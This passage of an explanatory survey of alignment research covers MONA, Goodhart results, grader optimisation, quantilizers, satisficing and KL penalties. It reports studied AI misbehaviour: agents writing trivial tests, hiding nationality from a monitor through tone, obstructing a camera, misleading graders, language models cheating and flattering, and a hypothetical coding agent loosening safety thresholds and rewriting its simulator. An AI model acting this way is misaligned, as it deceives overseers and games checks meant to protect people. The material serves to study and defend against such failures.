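The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps that look useful to the overseer. An early step that sets up a later trick gets no extra reward unless the overseer approves of it. The Google DeepMind researchers tested this in three environments they built so that multi-step cheating would increase the agent's reward.

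In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. Another model rewarded the tests for being correct but not for being thorough. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests and then poor programs that passed them. It earned a high measured reward but did poorly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the programs were better, even though both agents received the same rewards for each step.

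In the second environment, the same kind of model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent achieved roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and the swap did not affect it.

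The third was a small grid in which an agent earns a point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in, so an agent that first obstructs the camera's view can score twice. The researchers varied the agent's horizon, the number of steps it optimised over. Agents with short horizons behaved as intended, and agents with long horizons obstructed the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but some horizon still gave good performance without cheating. As in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, an intermediate horizon worked best when the guidance was poor.

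The approval has to depend on whether a step seems sensible to the overseer in advance, rather than on its results. In the loan task, the researchers also tried letting a fixed copy of the decision-maker finish the task and using the copy's reward as the approval. The hidden signals returned because the agent learned to write summaries that influenced the copy.

This requirement also lowers performance, because an agent trained with MONA will not learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. The paper's example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant. The three environments give little evidence of how large this loss in performance is, because in each of them the strategy that MONA prevented was a form of cheating. In a task with an accurate reward, such as Go, MONA would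 weaken the agent for no benefit.

MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still write a program that just returns the expected answers to the tests, and an agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about one action. The designer therefore has to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge, which may be a severe restriction for a very capable agent. In January 2025, the researchers did not recommend the method for the systems of the time, whose cheating they considered detectable and limited in its harm.

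## Plans that exploit what the evaluator misses

If a navigation program's map lists a farm track as a main road, the program will overrate a route that uses the track every time it scores it. Averaging a hundred scores won't help, because the error comes from the route including the track. When errors depend on what a plan contains in this way, choosing the highest-scoring plan can do worse on average than choosing at random, which cannot happen when errors are independent of true value.

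An evaluator can overrate a plan because its score leaves out something that matters, so plans score higher by sacrificing it. A plan can also influence the evaluator, for example by being persuasive. These two cases roughly match the extremal and adversarial kinds of Goodhart's law.

### Aims that the score leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of them. They assume the following:

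- True value rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited. The cost of a state of the world also rises with every attribute, and it may not exceed a fixed limit.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The score depends only on the mentioned attributes and rises with each of them.
- The machine keeps changing the world until the score is as high as the resources allow.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the score is at its lowest possible value there. If one were higher, lowering it slightly would free resources that the machine could spend on an attribute the score includes. The score would then rise, so the state could not have been the highest-scoring one. The proof doesn't assume that the machine is hostile towards the omitted attributes, only that they use resources that could raise the score.

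One example is a system that recommends content to users. Its true value is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers score only revenue and engagement. The four attributes start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a true value of 18. Optimising the designers' score can first raise the true value to its maximum of 20, with every attribute at 5. If optimisation continues, revenue and engagement end at 7.1 and the other two at zero, for a true value of 14.1.

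### An example with two aims

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* analyses the same model from the standpoint of decision theory and gives an example with two attributes. The example's numbers could describe a hospital that has 20 units of staff time to divide between speed and care. Reaching level x of speed takes 2^x units and reaching level y of care takes 2^y units, so each further level doubles the time needed. Neither level can fall below zero. True value is x + y, but the hospital's planning system scores only speed.

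The best plan puts both at 3.32, for a true value of 6.64. Suppose the hospital starts with both at 3, which uses 16 of the 20 units.

| Speed (scored) | Care (not scored) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the system uses idle staff time, and the hospital improves. After that, it can increase speed only by reducing care, and each further gain requires a larger loss of care. The last quarter-level gain in speed lowers care by two levels.

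The same thing can happen in a best-of-N search. Suppose every candidate plan uses all 20 units, gives speed and care the minimum of one unit each, and divides the other 18 at random. The evaluator measures speed without error.

| Candidates (N) | Average speed | Average care | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 6.08 |
| 10 | 4.11 | 1.20 | 5.31 |
| 100 | 4.23 | 0.22 | 4.46 |

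Going from 10 candidates to 100 raises speed by 0.12 and lowers care by 0.98. More search never helps in this example, because no plan leaves staff time idle. If some did, a small search might raise true value by ruling them out.

The example also suggests why a score that looks reliable can fail. Across many hospitals, speed and care may go together, because hospitals with more staff do better at both. A designer who checked the score against those hospitals would find a good correlation. Within one hospital's fixed budget, however, speed and care compete, and a search over its plans can exploit this by trading care for speed. Neth gives this kind of explanation for correlations that vanish under optimisation, and notes that the proof holds even when the scored attribute has no value of its own.

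### When maximising the score does harm

The damage at the hospital is limited because care can't fall below zero. If care could become harmful enough to reach −10, the system would push it there. Speed would rise from 4.25 to 4.32, and true value would fall from 4.25 to about −5.7. With a lower limit of −100, true value would fall to about −96, with almost no further gain in speed.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the condition under which losses can grow without bound like this. For any level of true value, the set of states that the resources allow and that reach at least this level, ignoring the lower limits on attributes, must be *compact*. Here, this means that the set includes its boundary and doesn't extend to infinity in any direction, so anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually runs out of resources or falls below the chosen level.

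The condition holds for every level if and only if optimising any incomplete score can do unlimited harm. That is, for any level of true value and any attribute the score omits, optimisation ends at or below that level if the attribute can fall far enough.

The proof of the harmful direction starts from the set's highest-scoring state, which exists if the set is compact. From that state, the machine can lower the omitted attribute and use the freed resources to increase a scored one, which raises the score further. The new state therefore lies outside the set, and its true value is below the chosen level.

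Diminishing returns make the condition likely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the true value gained per unit of resources used to increase it. The condition holds if sensitivity never rises as an attribute grows and eventually approaches zero. This result assumes that each attribute contributes separately to value and to resource use, and that the resources needed per unit increase in an attribute never approach zero.

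Neth finds this condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't show that maximising the score does harm in a given case. If the hospital had started with speed and care both at 2, maximising the score would have raised true value from 4 to 4.25, even though the condition holds. The condition is also too strong, since it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Rescaling the hospital's true value to lie between 0 and 1, while keeping every plan in the same order, breaks the condition without changing any of the system's choices.

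Neth proposes two replacements:

- *Minimal Balance*: every plan with the highest achievable true value leaves at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. Maximising the score then cannot lead to the best outcome.
- *Actual Balance*: at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum at the start, and every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the start. Maximising the score then ends up worse than doing nothing.

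The hospital satisfies Minimal Balance, since the best plan has care at 3.32. It satisfies Actual Balance for the start worth 6 but not for the start worth 4, because no achievable plan without care is worth more than 4.25.

The conditions correspond to different losses. Maximising speed leaves the hospital 2.39 worse off than the best plan would, whatever its starting point. Compared with making no change, the hospital loses 1.75 from the better starting point and gains 0.25 from the worse one. Measuring care and finding the best plan is worth doing if the resources it uses are worth less than 2.39.

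Actual Balance seems the more useful condition for a designer, who can check it without a formula for true value. The designer only has to ask whether the hospital would be worse than it is today if care fell to its minimum, no matter how fast the hospital became. For most things people value, the answer is probably yes.

However, these theorems all describe the result of complete optimisation. They don't establish how many candidates a search can consider before true value falls, and Neth acknowledges that finding that number would require further assumptions about the search. A real planner may also lack the control to push every omitted attribute to its minimum.

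### Changing the score along the way

One safeguard is to forbid the machine from changing any attribute that the score omits. Any increase in a suitable score then also increases true value. But the designer has to protect attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

People could also replace the score from time to time. In the worst case this guarantees nothing, because the machine could destroy an omitted attribute for a negligible gain in the score before anyone reacts. The only safe policy would be to switch the machine off at once. But if the machine wastes nothing and lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for a scored one, optimizing a score made up of the most sensitive attributes raises true value, as long as the world stays close to its current state.

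At the hospital, if speed is at 2 and care is at 3, a little extra staff time adds twice as much speed as care, so the score should measure speed. Once speed overtakes care, people should switch the score to care. Repeating this brings both towards 3.32. This requires people to be able to change the score faster than the machine changes the world. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine also leaves every unscored attribute alone, and the value and cost functions have a suitable shape, scoring the most and least sensitive attributes together leads to the best achievable outcome.

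Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and its effect on true value, and that anyone who could do so would not need an incomplete score. The objection seems serious for the guarantee of reaching the best outcome, but it may matter less for modest improvements, since hospital staff can often tell that care has become scarce without measuring it. Neth suggests a less demanding policy: stop optimising once things get worse, and look for a better score. Even this can fail if the harm appears late or has several possible causes.

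### Plans that mislead the judge

A plan can also cause the evaluator to misjudge it. Alex Turner (2022), in *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans*, considers an AI system that is supposed to make diamonds. Its actor proposes plans, and its grader predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce, perhaps by modelling what an intelligent person would conclude after studying it. Suppose training succeeds in making the actor want the highest possible grade. A plan that makes many diamonds gets a high grade, but a plan that confuses the modelled person into reporting an absurdly large number gets a higher one. The actor therefore has a reason to look for confusing plans.

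Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard, while the other cares about what the mother would rate as working hard and uses a mental model of her to predict this. The children behave alike when they are young. As the second child learns more about the mother's blind spots, it can find easier ways to earn a high rating.

Turner calls the second child's motivation *grader optimisation*. The term is narrower than it may sound:

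- Someone who thinks of three plans and picks the one that feels best is using a grader, but is not a grader optimiser unless the good feeling is the goal.
- Rewarding a system during training does not necessarily make it want rewards or high grades.
- The actor need not tamper with any equipment. It can mislead the grader through the content of its plans alone.

A wide search increases the danger even if the planner doesn't intend to mislead anyone. Suppose an evaluator judges every plan perfectly except for one in a million, which it rates above all others. Ordinary plans have normally distributed true values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the misleading plans are worth −1,000.

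| Candidates (N) | True value with no misleading plans | Chance of drawing a misleading plan | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.001% | 1.53 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.01% | 2.41 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.1% | 2.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1% | −6.1 |

The benefit of further search grows slowly, while the chance of drawing a misleading plan grows almost in proportion to N. This calculation assumes the planner draws candidates blindly. A grader optimiser would deliberately look for misleading plans and could find one in far fewer attempts.

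The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10 billion ten-step plans and 10²⁰ twenty-step plans. If one plan in a trillion misleads the grader, there are probably none among the ten-step plans and about 100 million among the twenty-step plans.

Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident even if the grader was somewhat more intelligent than the actor. These are personal estimates, not based on measurements. Turner expected much less trouble when the actor has only a few simple actions to choose from. This matters for training methods such as *MONA*, in which an overseer approves one step at a time. Turner thought that even a step of three paragraphs of English gives the actor enough room to manipulate the overseer.

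Turner also considers the design wasteful, because the actor puts effort into trying to deceive the grader and the designers have to work to prevent it. Turner argues that it would be better to build an agent that cares about diamonds and has no interest in its own grades.

### Would a sensible planner search everything?

A planner can also judge its own method of searching. Vivek Hebbar formalized this in a reply to Turner's essay. Suppose an agent knows that its evaluator only approximates what it wants, and it considers the plan "search as widely as possible and do whatever scores highest". It can predict that this search would find something that scores well but is bad, so it gives the wide search a low score and searches less widely. In the last table, an agent that knew the odds would choose to search 100 candidates rather than 10,000.

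Turner relies on a similar idea in a sequel to the essay, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*. An agent's values guide what it thinks about next, so an agent that wants to learn will avoid ideas likely to trick it into learning less. Its values don't have to be right about every possible plan, because the agent doesn't look for the plans on which they fail.

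Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, doubted that this removes the danger. People assess their own thinking too, yet they fall for scams and sometimes talk themselves into destructive ideologies. Dai observed that searching more widely makes a person more likely to find an unusually good idea, but also a disastrous one. A person can respond by adjusting the search or by improving their judgement so that a wider search is less risky. Dai also questioned how an agent could measure its evaluator against what it "really" wants, since people have no written definition of their own ideal values. The agent can partly do this by comparing what it expected of a plan with how it judged the result afterwards, but this works only for mistakes that it survives and recognises.

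Dai's other example was charitable funders, who receive some exaggerated proposals. They respond by making their reviews harder to game, and nobody concludes that they should stop evaluating proposals. Turner agreed that evaluators need such defences against other people with their own aims, but saw no reason to build an AI system that contains its own adversary. Turner also conceded that people mislead themselves more often than the original argument allowed.

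Steven Byrnes, who also writes about AI alignment, thought the essay conflated two situations. In the first, an agent lists plans and part of it grades them, which is close to a truism about people, who do what feels like a good idea. In the second, the agent also knows about its own grader and aims for high grades. Byrnes compared this to a hedonist who looks for ways to feel good about their own thoughts. Turner replied that they did not seem to disagree, since the essay objects only to the second situation.

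Byrnes agreed that grader optimisation would probably end in catastrophe if the grader is simple and fixed, judges plans only by their eventual consequences, and has to assess very unusual plans. A grader that develops gradually as the range of plans expands, or that rejects some plans for the methods they use, might be safer.

### Where the evaluator's errors go

The most direct objection to Turner's remedy came from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. Designers still have to make the agent care about diamonds, and this can also go wrong. If they mistake pictures of diamonds for diamonds and reward a system for a plan that produces the pictures, it may come to value pictures. A child taught to value hard work may instead learn to value difficulty and take ever harder courses while their grades collapse. In each case, a capable agent then skillfully pursues the wrong thing. Avoiding this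 requires accurate evaluation during training, so Shah argued that Turner's proposal still needs a good evaluator.

Charles Foster defended Turner's view in an exchange with Shah, arguing that a grader optimiser is safe only if the actor wants the right grades and the grader withstands everything the actor can devise, even after the actor becomes more intelligent. An agent that cares about diamonds only has to acquire the right goal. It may still make mistakes, but it will try to correct them because they mean fewer diamonds. Shah accepted this description but thought that both designs depend on the same ability to judge what a system is doing and why, so someone who could reliably instil the right goal could probably also build a grader that the actor couldn't fool.

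Their views ended up fairly close. Foster still thought the agent with its own goal was more promising, but agreed that this was not obvious. Shah accepted that a successfully instilled goal would solve the problem, and expected most near-future AI systems to have goals of this kind. But Shah preferred a grader when people do not yet know what they want, because it can favour plans that help them find out.

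Turner conceded that an agent with good goals can still choose a terrible plan by mistake, such as asking an unqualified friend to operate on its brain to make it more hardworking. Turner also conceded that a wide search is harmless if the grader approves only a short list of plans that people wrote in advance, though such a system could not find anything its designers didn't already know.

The exchange uses thought experiments, so it can't show how often real systems learn to pursue grades. Foster's distinction still matters when choosing a search budget, because a generator that tries to produce good plans runs into the evaluator's errors only by chance, while one that tries to produce high scores looks for them. But Shah seems right that training moves much of the burden of evaluation to an earlier stage.

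### Cheating by language models

Language models already exploit what their evaluators miss. According to Neth, they cheat on programming and problem-solving tasks and hide it, and models trained on human feedback become flattering and deceptive because users like such answers.

Cheating alone does not show what goal a model has. A model could cheat because its goal is to get high scores, or because it picked up the habit in training without having that goal.

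## Limiting how hard the search selects

A designer who doesn't know which plans an evaluator overrates can still limit how likely the search is to choose one of them. The crudest way is to draw fewer candidates. Other methods cap how much more likely a plan is to be chosen by the search than drawn from the base distribution, stop the search once a plan scores well enough, or penalise distance from the base distribution. These methods differ considerably in what they guarantee.

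### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* in a 2016 workshop paper. It picks a plan at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the base distribution, whereas a maximiser picks the plan with the highest score. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer picks from the top 1%. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

*New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, uses the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. If the base distribution consists of plans that human traders would make, very few of them would crash the market. A plan chosen at random from the more profitable ones probably won't crash it, but the most profitable plan might.

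To state the guarantee, give every plan a cost of zero or more for the harm that its score overlooks. The plans in the top fraction have a total base probability of q. The quantilizer multiplies each of their probabilities by 1/q and never picks the others, so no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. (If the cut-off falls in the middle of a group of tied plans, those rise by less.) Therefore

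expected cost = Σ P(plan) × cost(plan) ≤ Σ (base probability / q) × cost(plan) = (1/q) × expected cost of a base draw

The proof uses nothing about the costs except that they aren't negative, so the guarantee covers harms that nobody has thought of.

No rule achieves a higher average score than a quantilizer while guaranteeing, for every cost function, an expected cost of at most 1/q times the base distribution's. One possible cost function puts all the cost on a single plan, so a rule with this guarantee can't pick any plan more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. Under that cap, a rule gets the highest average score by picking the highest-scoring plan as often as allowed, then the next highest, until the probabilities add up to 1, which is how a quantilizer chooses.

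A system can draw K candidates and pick at random among the m with the highest scores. A group of plans with base probability p supplies K × p of the candidates on average, and each candidate has at most a 1/m chance of being picked. The chance of picking a plan from the group is therefore at most K/m times p. Picking from the top 100 of 10,000 candidates limits the increase to a factor of 100.

### The same bound for best-of-N

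Best-of-N is the case with m = 1, so it multiplies the probability of any set of plans by at most N. There is also a direct proof. The search can choose a plan from the set only if at least one of its N draws lands there, and the chance of that is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ N × p

Best-of-100 and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 thus have the same worst case. If scores follow a normal distribution, the quantilizer's choice averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for best-of-100. A more practical difference is that adding candidates makes best-of-N select harder, while for a quantilizer with q fixed at 0.01 it only locates the top 1% more exactly.

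Either rule reaches the worst case only if the evaluator ranks the harmful plans above nearly everything else. If the evaluator scores them like any other plan, selection does not change their probability, and if it gives them low scores, selection makes them rarer.

### How the risk adds up

Suppose one base plan in a million is catastrophic. With N = 100, the chance of carrying out a catastrophic plan is at most 1 in 10,000 per decision. That may sound acceptable, but over 1,000 decisions the bound reaches 1 in 10, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a system that does no selecting. To keep the total risk over T decisions below R, a designer needs

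N ≤ R / (T × p)

For a total risk of 1% over 1,000 decisions, N can be at most 10. Over 10,000 decisions, it can be at most 1, which means no selection.

This sum assumes that a single decision causes the catastrophe. Decisions that are harmless individually can also cause harm together, and then the risk grows much faster. Suppose a system makes two decisions, each a choice of a number between 0 and 1, where the score is the sum of the two numbers and q is one eighth. If the system quantilizes each decision separately, both numbers lie in the top eighth of their range. Only 1 in 64 pairs from the base distribution meet that condition, so the probability of a harmful pair can rise 64-fold. If the system quantilizes the pair as a whole, that probability can rise only 8-fold, but the average score is 1.67 instead of 1.88.

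Taylor's extreme example is a program that buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as software. A particular sequence of trades could encode a dangerous program. If the base distribution buys or sells with equal probability, no single trade can be more than twice as likely as usual, but the whole sequence can be 2^1,000,000 times as likely, so limiting each step doesn't limit the whole plan.

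The sum also assumes that p stays at one in a million. After many selected decisions, a system may reach a situation that the people it imitates never faced, where nobody has measured p.

### What the base distribution has to provide

The bound is only useful if good plans are much more common than catastrophic ones. If a share g of base plans is good enough for the task, a search needs roughly 1/g candidates to find one, and the risk can rise to about p/g. When one plan in a hundred is good and one in a million is catastrophic, the risk can be as high as about 1 in 10,000. When good plans are also one in a million, as they might be for an unsolved problem, the bound is about 1 and so gives no protection. A quantilizer is therefore best suited to doing an ordinary job somewhat better than usual.

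Taylor worried that many ordinary actions may have large good or bad effects that people can't foresee and that cancel out on average. Selecting by a score that overlooks the benefits could keep the bad effects and lose the good ones that offset them.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, turns this worry into exact conditions. Call the difference between a plan's true value and its score its hidden value. Carey assumes that the base distribution consists of human demonstrations whose hidden value averages at least −k. Which rule then has the best guaranteed performance depends on how wrong the score can be in each direction:

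- If the score never understates true value by more than c, a quantilizer gives the best guarantee. Its expected true value is at least its expected score minus k/q + c(1 − q)/q.
- If the score can understate true value without limit but never overstates it by more than c, the best guarantee comes either from maximising the score or from imitating the demonstrations.
- If neither error has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

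The blog post *When to use quantilization* notes that Taylor's original setting is the first condition with c = 0. In an invented example that shows why a larger c matters, half of the demonstrations have a hidden value of +100 and the other half −100, so k is zero. If the half with hidden harms has the higher scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only from that half and loses 100 every time, as the formula allows.

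Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score left something out. Each quantilizer learned by imitating the highest-scoring demonstrations, and Carey compared it with one system that imitated all the demonstrations and another trained to maximise the score.

| Task | Score | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
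| Make a one-legged robot hop forward | Average forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Play video pinball without trapping the ball | Points in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it kept scoring |

The quantilizers achieved a higher true value than the maximisers on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse on the other two. Pinball was the only task that met the condition for a guarantee, so the theory did not predict where quantilizing would help.

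This may be partly due to a shortage of examples, since there were only 380 recordings of pinball and the top 1% is about four games. The paper is also inconsistent about which values of q Carey ran. It gives a range from 0.125 to 0.5 but reports results for 0.01. The experiments support quantilizing over maximising a flawed score, but they give little reason to prefer quantilizing to imitation. *Quantilization*, an online reference entry last edited in 2024, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

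### Setting the limit from the evaluator's measured error

A designer can't choose q from the guarantee alone, because nobody knows the expected cost of a base draw. Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, has proposed deriving q from a measurement of how well the evaluator works on ordinary plans, so that a better evaluator permits a stronger search.

A simple version, which Taylor had worked out earlier, shows the idea. Let k now be the average size of the evaluator's error on plans from the base distribution. The size of an error is never negative, so the guarantee for costs applies to it, and the average error on a quantilizer's choices is at most k/q. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top fraction q then averages 1 − q/2, which gives

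expected true value ≥ 1 − q/2 − k/q

The right-hand side is highest at q = √(2k), where it equals 1 − √(2k).

| Average error on ordinary plans (k) | Best q | Guaranteed true value | Guarantee with q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.80 | none |
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.975 |

With an average error of 0.02, a designer who picks from the top 20% of plans is guaranteed an average true value of at least 0.80, while one who picks from the top 1% has no guarantee. If the average error were a hundredth as large, the designer could justify selecting ten times as hard, from the top 2%.

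The designer can estimate k by comparing scores with true values on plans that weren't used to train the evaluator, then adding a margin for sampling error. Bounds from theory alone need less data but are usually loose. Gillen cites a bound of about 16% on the error of a program that recognises handwritten digits, when the estimated error was 1.8%. Overestimating k by the same factor would make q three times larger than necessary.

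Gillen's full version uses an evaluator that gives each plan a probability distribution over its possible values. The designer measures how much probability the evaluator assigns to the true values of ordinary plans. This measurement limits how wrong the evaluator can be for a given strength of selection. The system then chooses the distribution over plans that has the best worst case across all the true values possible within that limit. The result is often a quantilizer, but sometimes the system also leaves out the highest-rated plans because the evaluator is too uncertain about them. Gillen has shown this only for small artificial examples.

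The method requires true values to lie in a known range, here 0 to 1. Accounting for a disaster worth −200 would require either using a much wider range, which loosens every bound, or handling the disaster separately.

The main objection, as with the share-trading program, is that a real agent builds its plan one action at a time, and actions that are each fairly likely can form a policy that is very unlikely as a whole. Gillen's answer is to fix the permitted distribution over whole policies first, then draw each action from it, given the actions already taken. If the system computes those probabilities exactly, the complete policy stays within the limit. A critic replied that exact calculation is rarely possible. Approximations could bring the problem back, because their errors multiply. If each of 50 actions is 10% more likely than it should be, the whole sequence is about 117 times as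 likely as it should be. Gillen's answer is right in principle, but long plans need better approximations than anyone has demonstrated.

### Settling for good enough

*Satisficing* means accepting any plan that meets a target instead of looking for the best one. In Stuart Armstrong's example, an agent values paperclips and has a target of nine. Once it is 90% sure that it has built ten, the expected number is nine, which meets the target. It then has no reason to turn more of the world into paperclips or to keep counting the ones it has.

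In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong objected that a satisficer that can modify itself or build other systems can easily meet its target by creating a maximiser. A maximiser with the same values would be at least as likely to produce the nine paperclips, and the satisficer's rule doesn't penalise extra ones. The satisficer need not create a maximiser, but its definition allows it to choose any acceptable plan, including that one.

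One way to fill that gap is to have the agent pick at random from the base plans that meet the target. Kwa and colleagues mention such an agent as an interpretation of their results on selection by a threshold. This agent is a quantilizer whose q is the share of base plans that pass. If scores are normally distributed and the target is two standard deviations above the mean, 2.3% of plans pass and the probability of a harmful plan can rise 44-fold. If the target is five standard deviations above the mean, about one plan in 3.5 million passes and the probability can rise by a factor of about 3.5 million. An ambitious target can therefore make the agent select extremely hard, and if errors are heavy-tailed and independent, this may gain nothing.

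A quantilizer handles Armstrong's case better, since it will rarely build a maximiser if the people it imitates rarely do. If one in a million base plans involves building a maximiser, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing such a plan in each decision. Gillen concedes that this can still happen, and the assumption that the people imitated rarely build maximisers looks weak for an agent that imitates AI engineers.

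*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes a later approach related to satisficing. In its simplest form, the agent tries to make the expected value of some quantity equal a target, rather than meet or exceed it. Overshooting then counts as a failure, although many different plans can still have the right expected value.

### Why a KL penalty is a weaker limit

Developers also use a KL penalty to keep a trained language model close to the original, which serves as the base distribution, but the penalty doesn't cap how much more likely any one plan can become. KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the probability ratio, and that average can stay small even when the ratio for a few plans is very large.

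If one in a million plans from the base distribution is catastrophic, a system with a KL divergence of at most 0.1 nats from that distribution can choose a catastrophic plan 1.2% of the time, which is 12,000 times the base rate. Best-of-100 sampling has a much larger divergence, 3.6 nats, but it chooses a catastrophic plan at most 0.01% of the time, so its maximum risk is less than a hundredth as large.

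Kwa and colleagues prove that heavy-tailed scores make this gap easy to exploit. In an invented example, scores in the base distribution exceed x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1. A trained model behaves exactly like the original, except that it picks a plan scoring above t with probability 10/t.

| Score threshold (t) | How often the model picks a plan above it | Increase in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
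|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 15 | 0.002 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 15 | 0.00003 |

The increase in average score stays the same while the divergence shrinks towards zero, so the penalty has little effect. A model can reach any average score with almost no penalty by raising both the 10 and t. If the high scores are errors unrelated to true value, its answers are no better than before. A cap on the probability ratio would prevent this. With q = 0.01, the model could pick plans scoring above 1,000 at most once in ten million decisions, adding 0.00015 to its average score. A penalty based on the χ² divergence would also be far larger than a KL penalty for such extreme ratios.

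The theorem shows that such models exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow without limit under an ordinary penalty, which might let true value rise too. They are more pessimistic about holding the divergence at a fixed level, as some developers do. They argue informally that a model must then exploit less often or give worse ordinary answers to make its exploits more extreme. Once most of the average score comes from exploits, giving worse ordinary answers lowers the score less than exploiting less often.

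When errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, true value rises without limit as the penalty gets weaker. A designer can make the tail light by clipping very high and very low scores, but for a trading agent this would remove the reason to avoid enormous losses.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B-alpha, seemed mostly light-tailed. Their adversarial search also directly tests whether a policy can gain much reward while diverging little from the base model. The best string it found for Starling was so improbable under the base model that using it in 1% of answers would produce a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. In the heavy-tailed example, changing the same share of answers produced a divergence of 0.15 nats and raised the average reward by 15.

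The search suggests that a KL penalty on these models is safe from this trick. The penalty may still fail for the more ordinary reason that errors depend on what an answer contains. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why training against imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

### How much information a safe objective needs

If a limit on selection compensates for a flawed objective, a good enough objective would make the limit unnecessary. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to calculate how good it would have to be. They consider objectives that judge only outcomes and that a designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns everything about the environment and maximises the objective.

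A result counts as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold V, which lies between the values of two baseline outcomes. In the first, a robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. In the second, a superintelligent robot maximises a random function of its camera images. It would rearrange the world to produce whatever images score highest, which would probably be terrible. The danger therefore comes from great competence in pursuing the wrong objective.

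Marklund and colleagues measure the objective's quality by the number of bits of information it contains about what the designer wants. To keep the agent above the threshold, it needs

bits ≥ (1/A) × [ V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b)) ]

Here b, roughly the value of maximising a random objective, is the average for the best such objective plus half a standard deviation. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent aiming for it would succeed, averaged over possible environments, and A is the highest attainability of any outcome.

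The term in square brackets is the information needed to single out a safe outcome. The designer has to supply it many times because nobody knows in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. In the simplest version of the proof, outcomes fall at random into 1/A groups and the environment allows only one of them. The objective has to rank a safe outcome at the top of every group, or the agent may be limited to a group where the top outcome is a disaster.

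With V = 0.5, b = 0.001 and A = one in a million, the bracket is about 4 bits and the total is 4 million bits. Each time a person picks the better of two outcomes, they supply at most one bit, so supplying the total would take at least 4 million comparisons, which is a lot of work but possible.

Marklund and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic conclusion because they consider much larger numbers. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its score counts outages and simulation tests passed, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and rewrites the simulator to keep passing the tests. An outcome in this example is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to list millions or billions of outcomes.

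These figures are illustrations, and the first probably overstates how much information is needed. Describing one outcome in full may take terabytes, but selecting any one of the safe outcomes takes only about 10 bits if one in a thousand is safe. The bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which nobody has measured.

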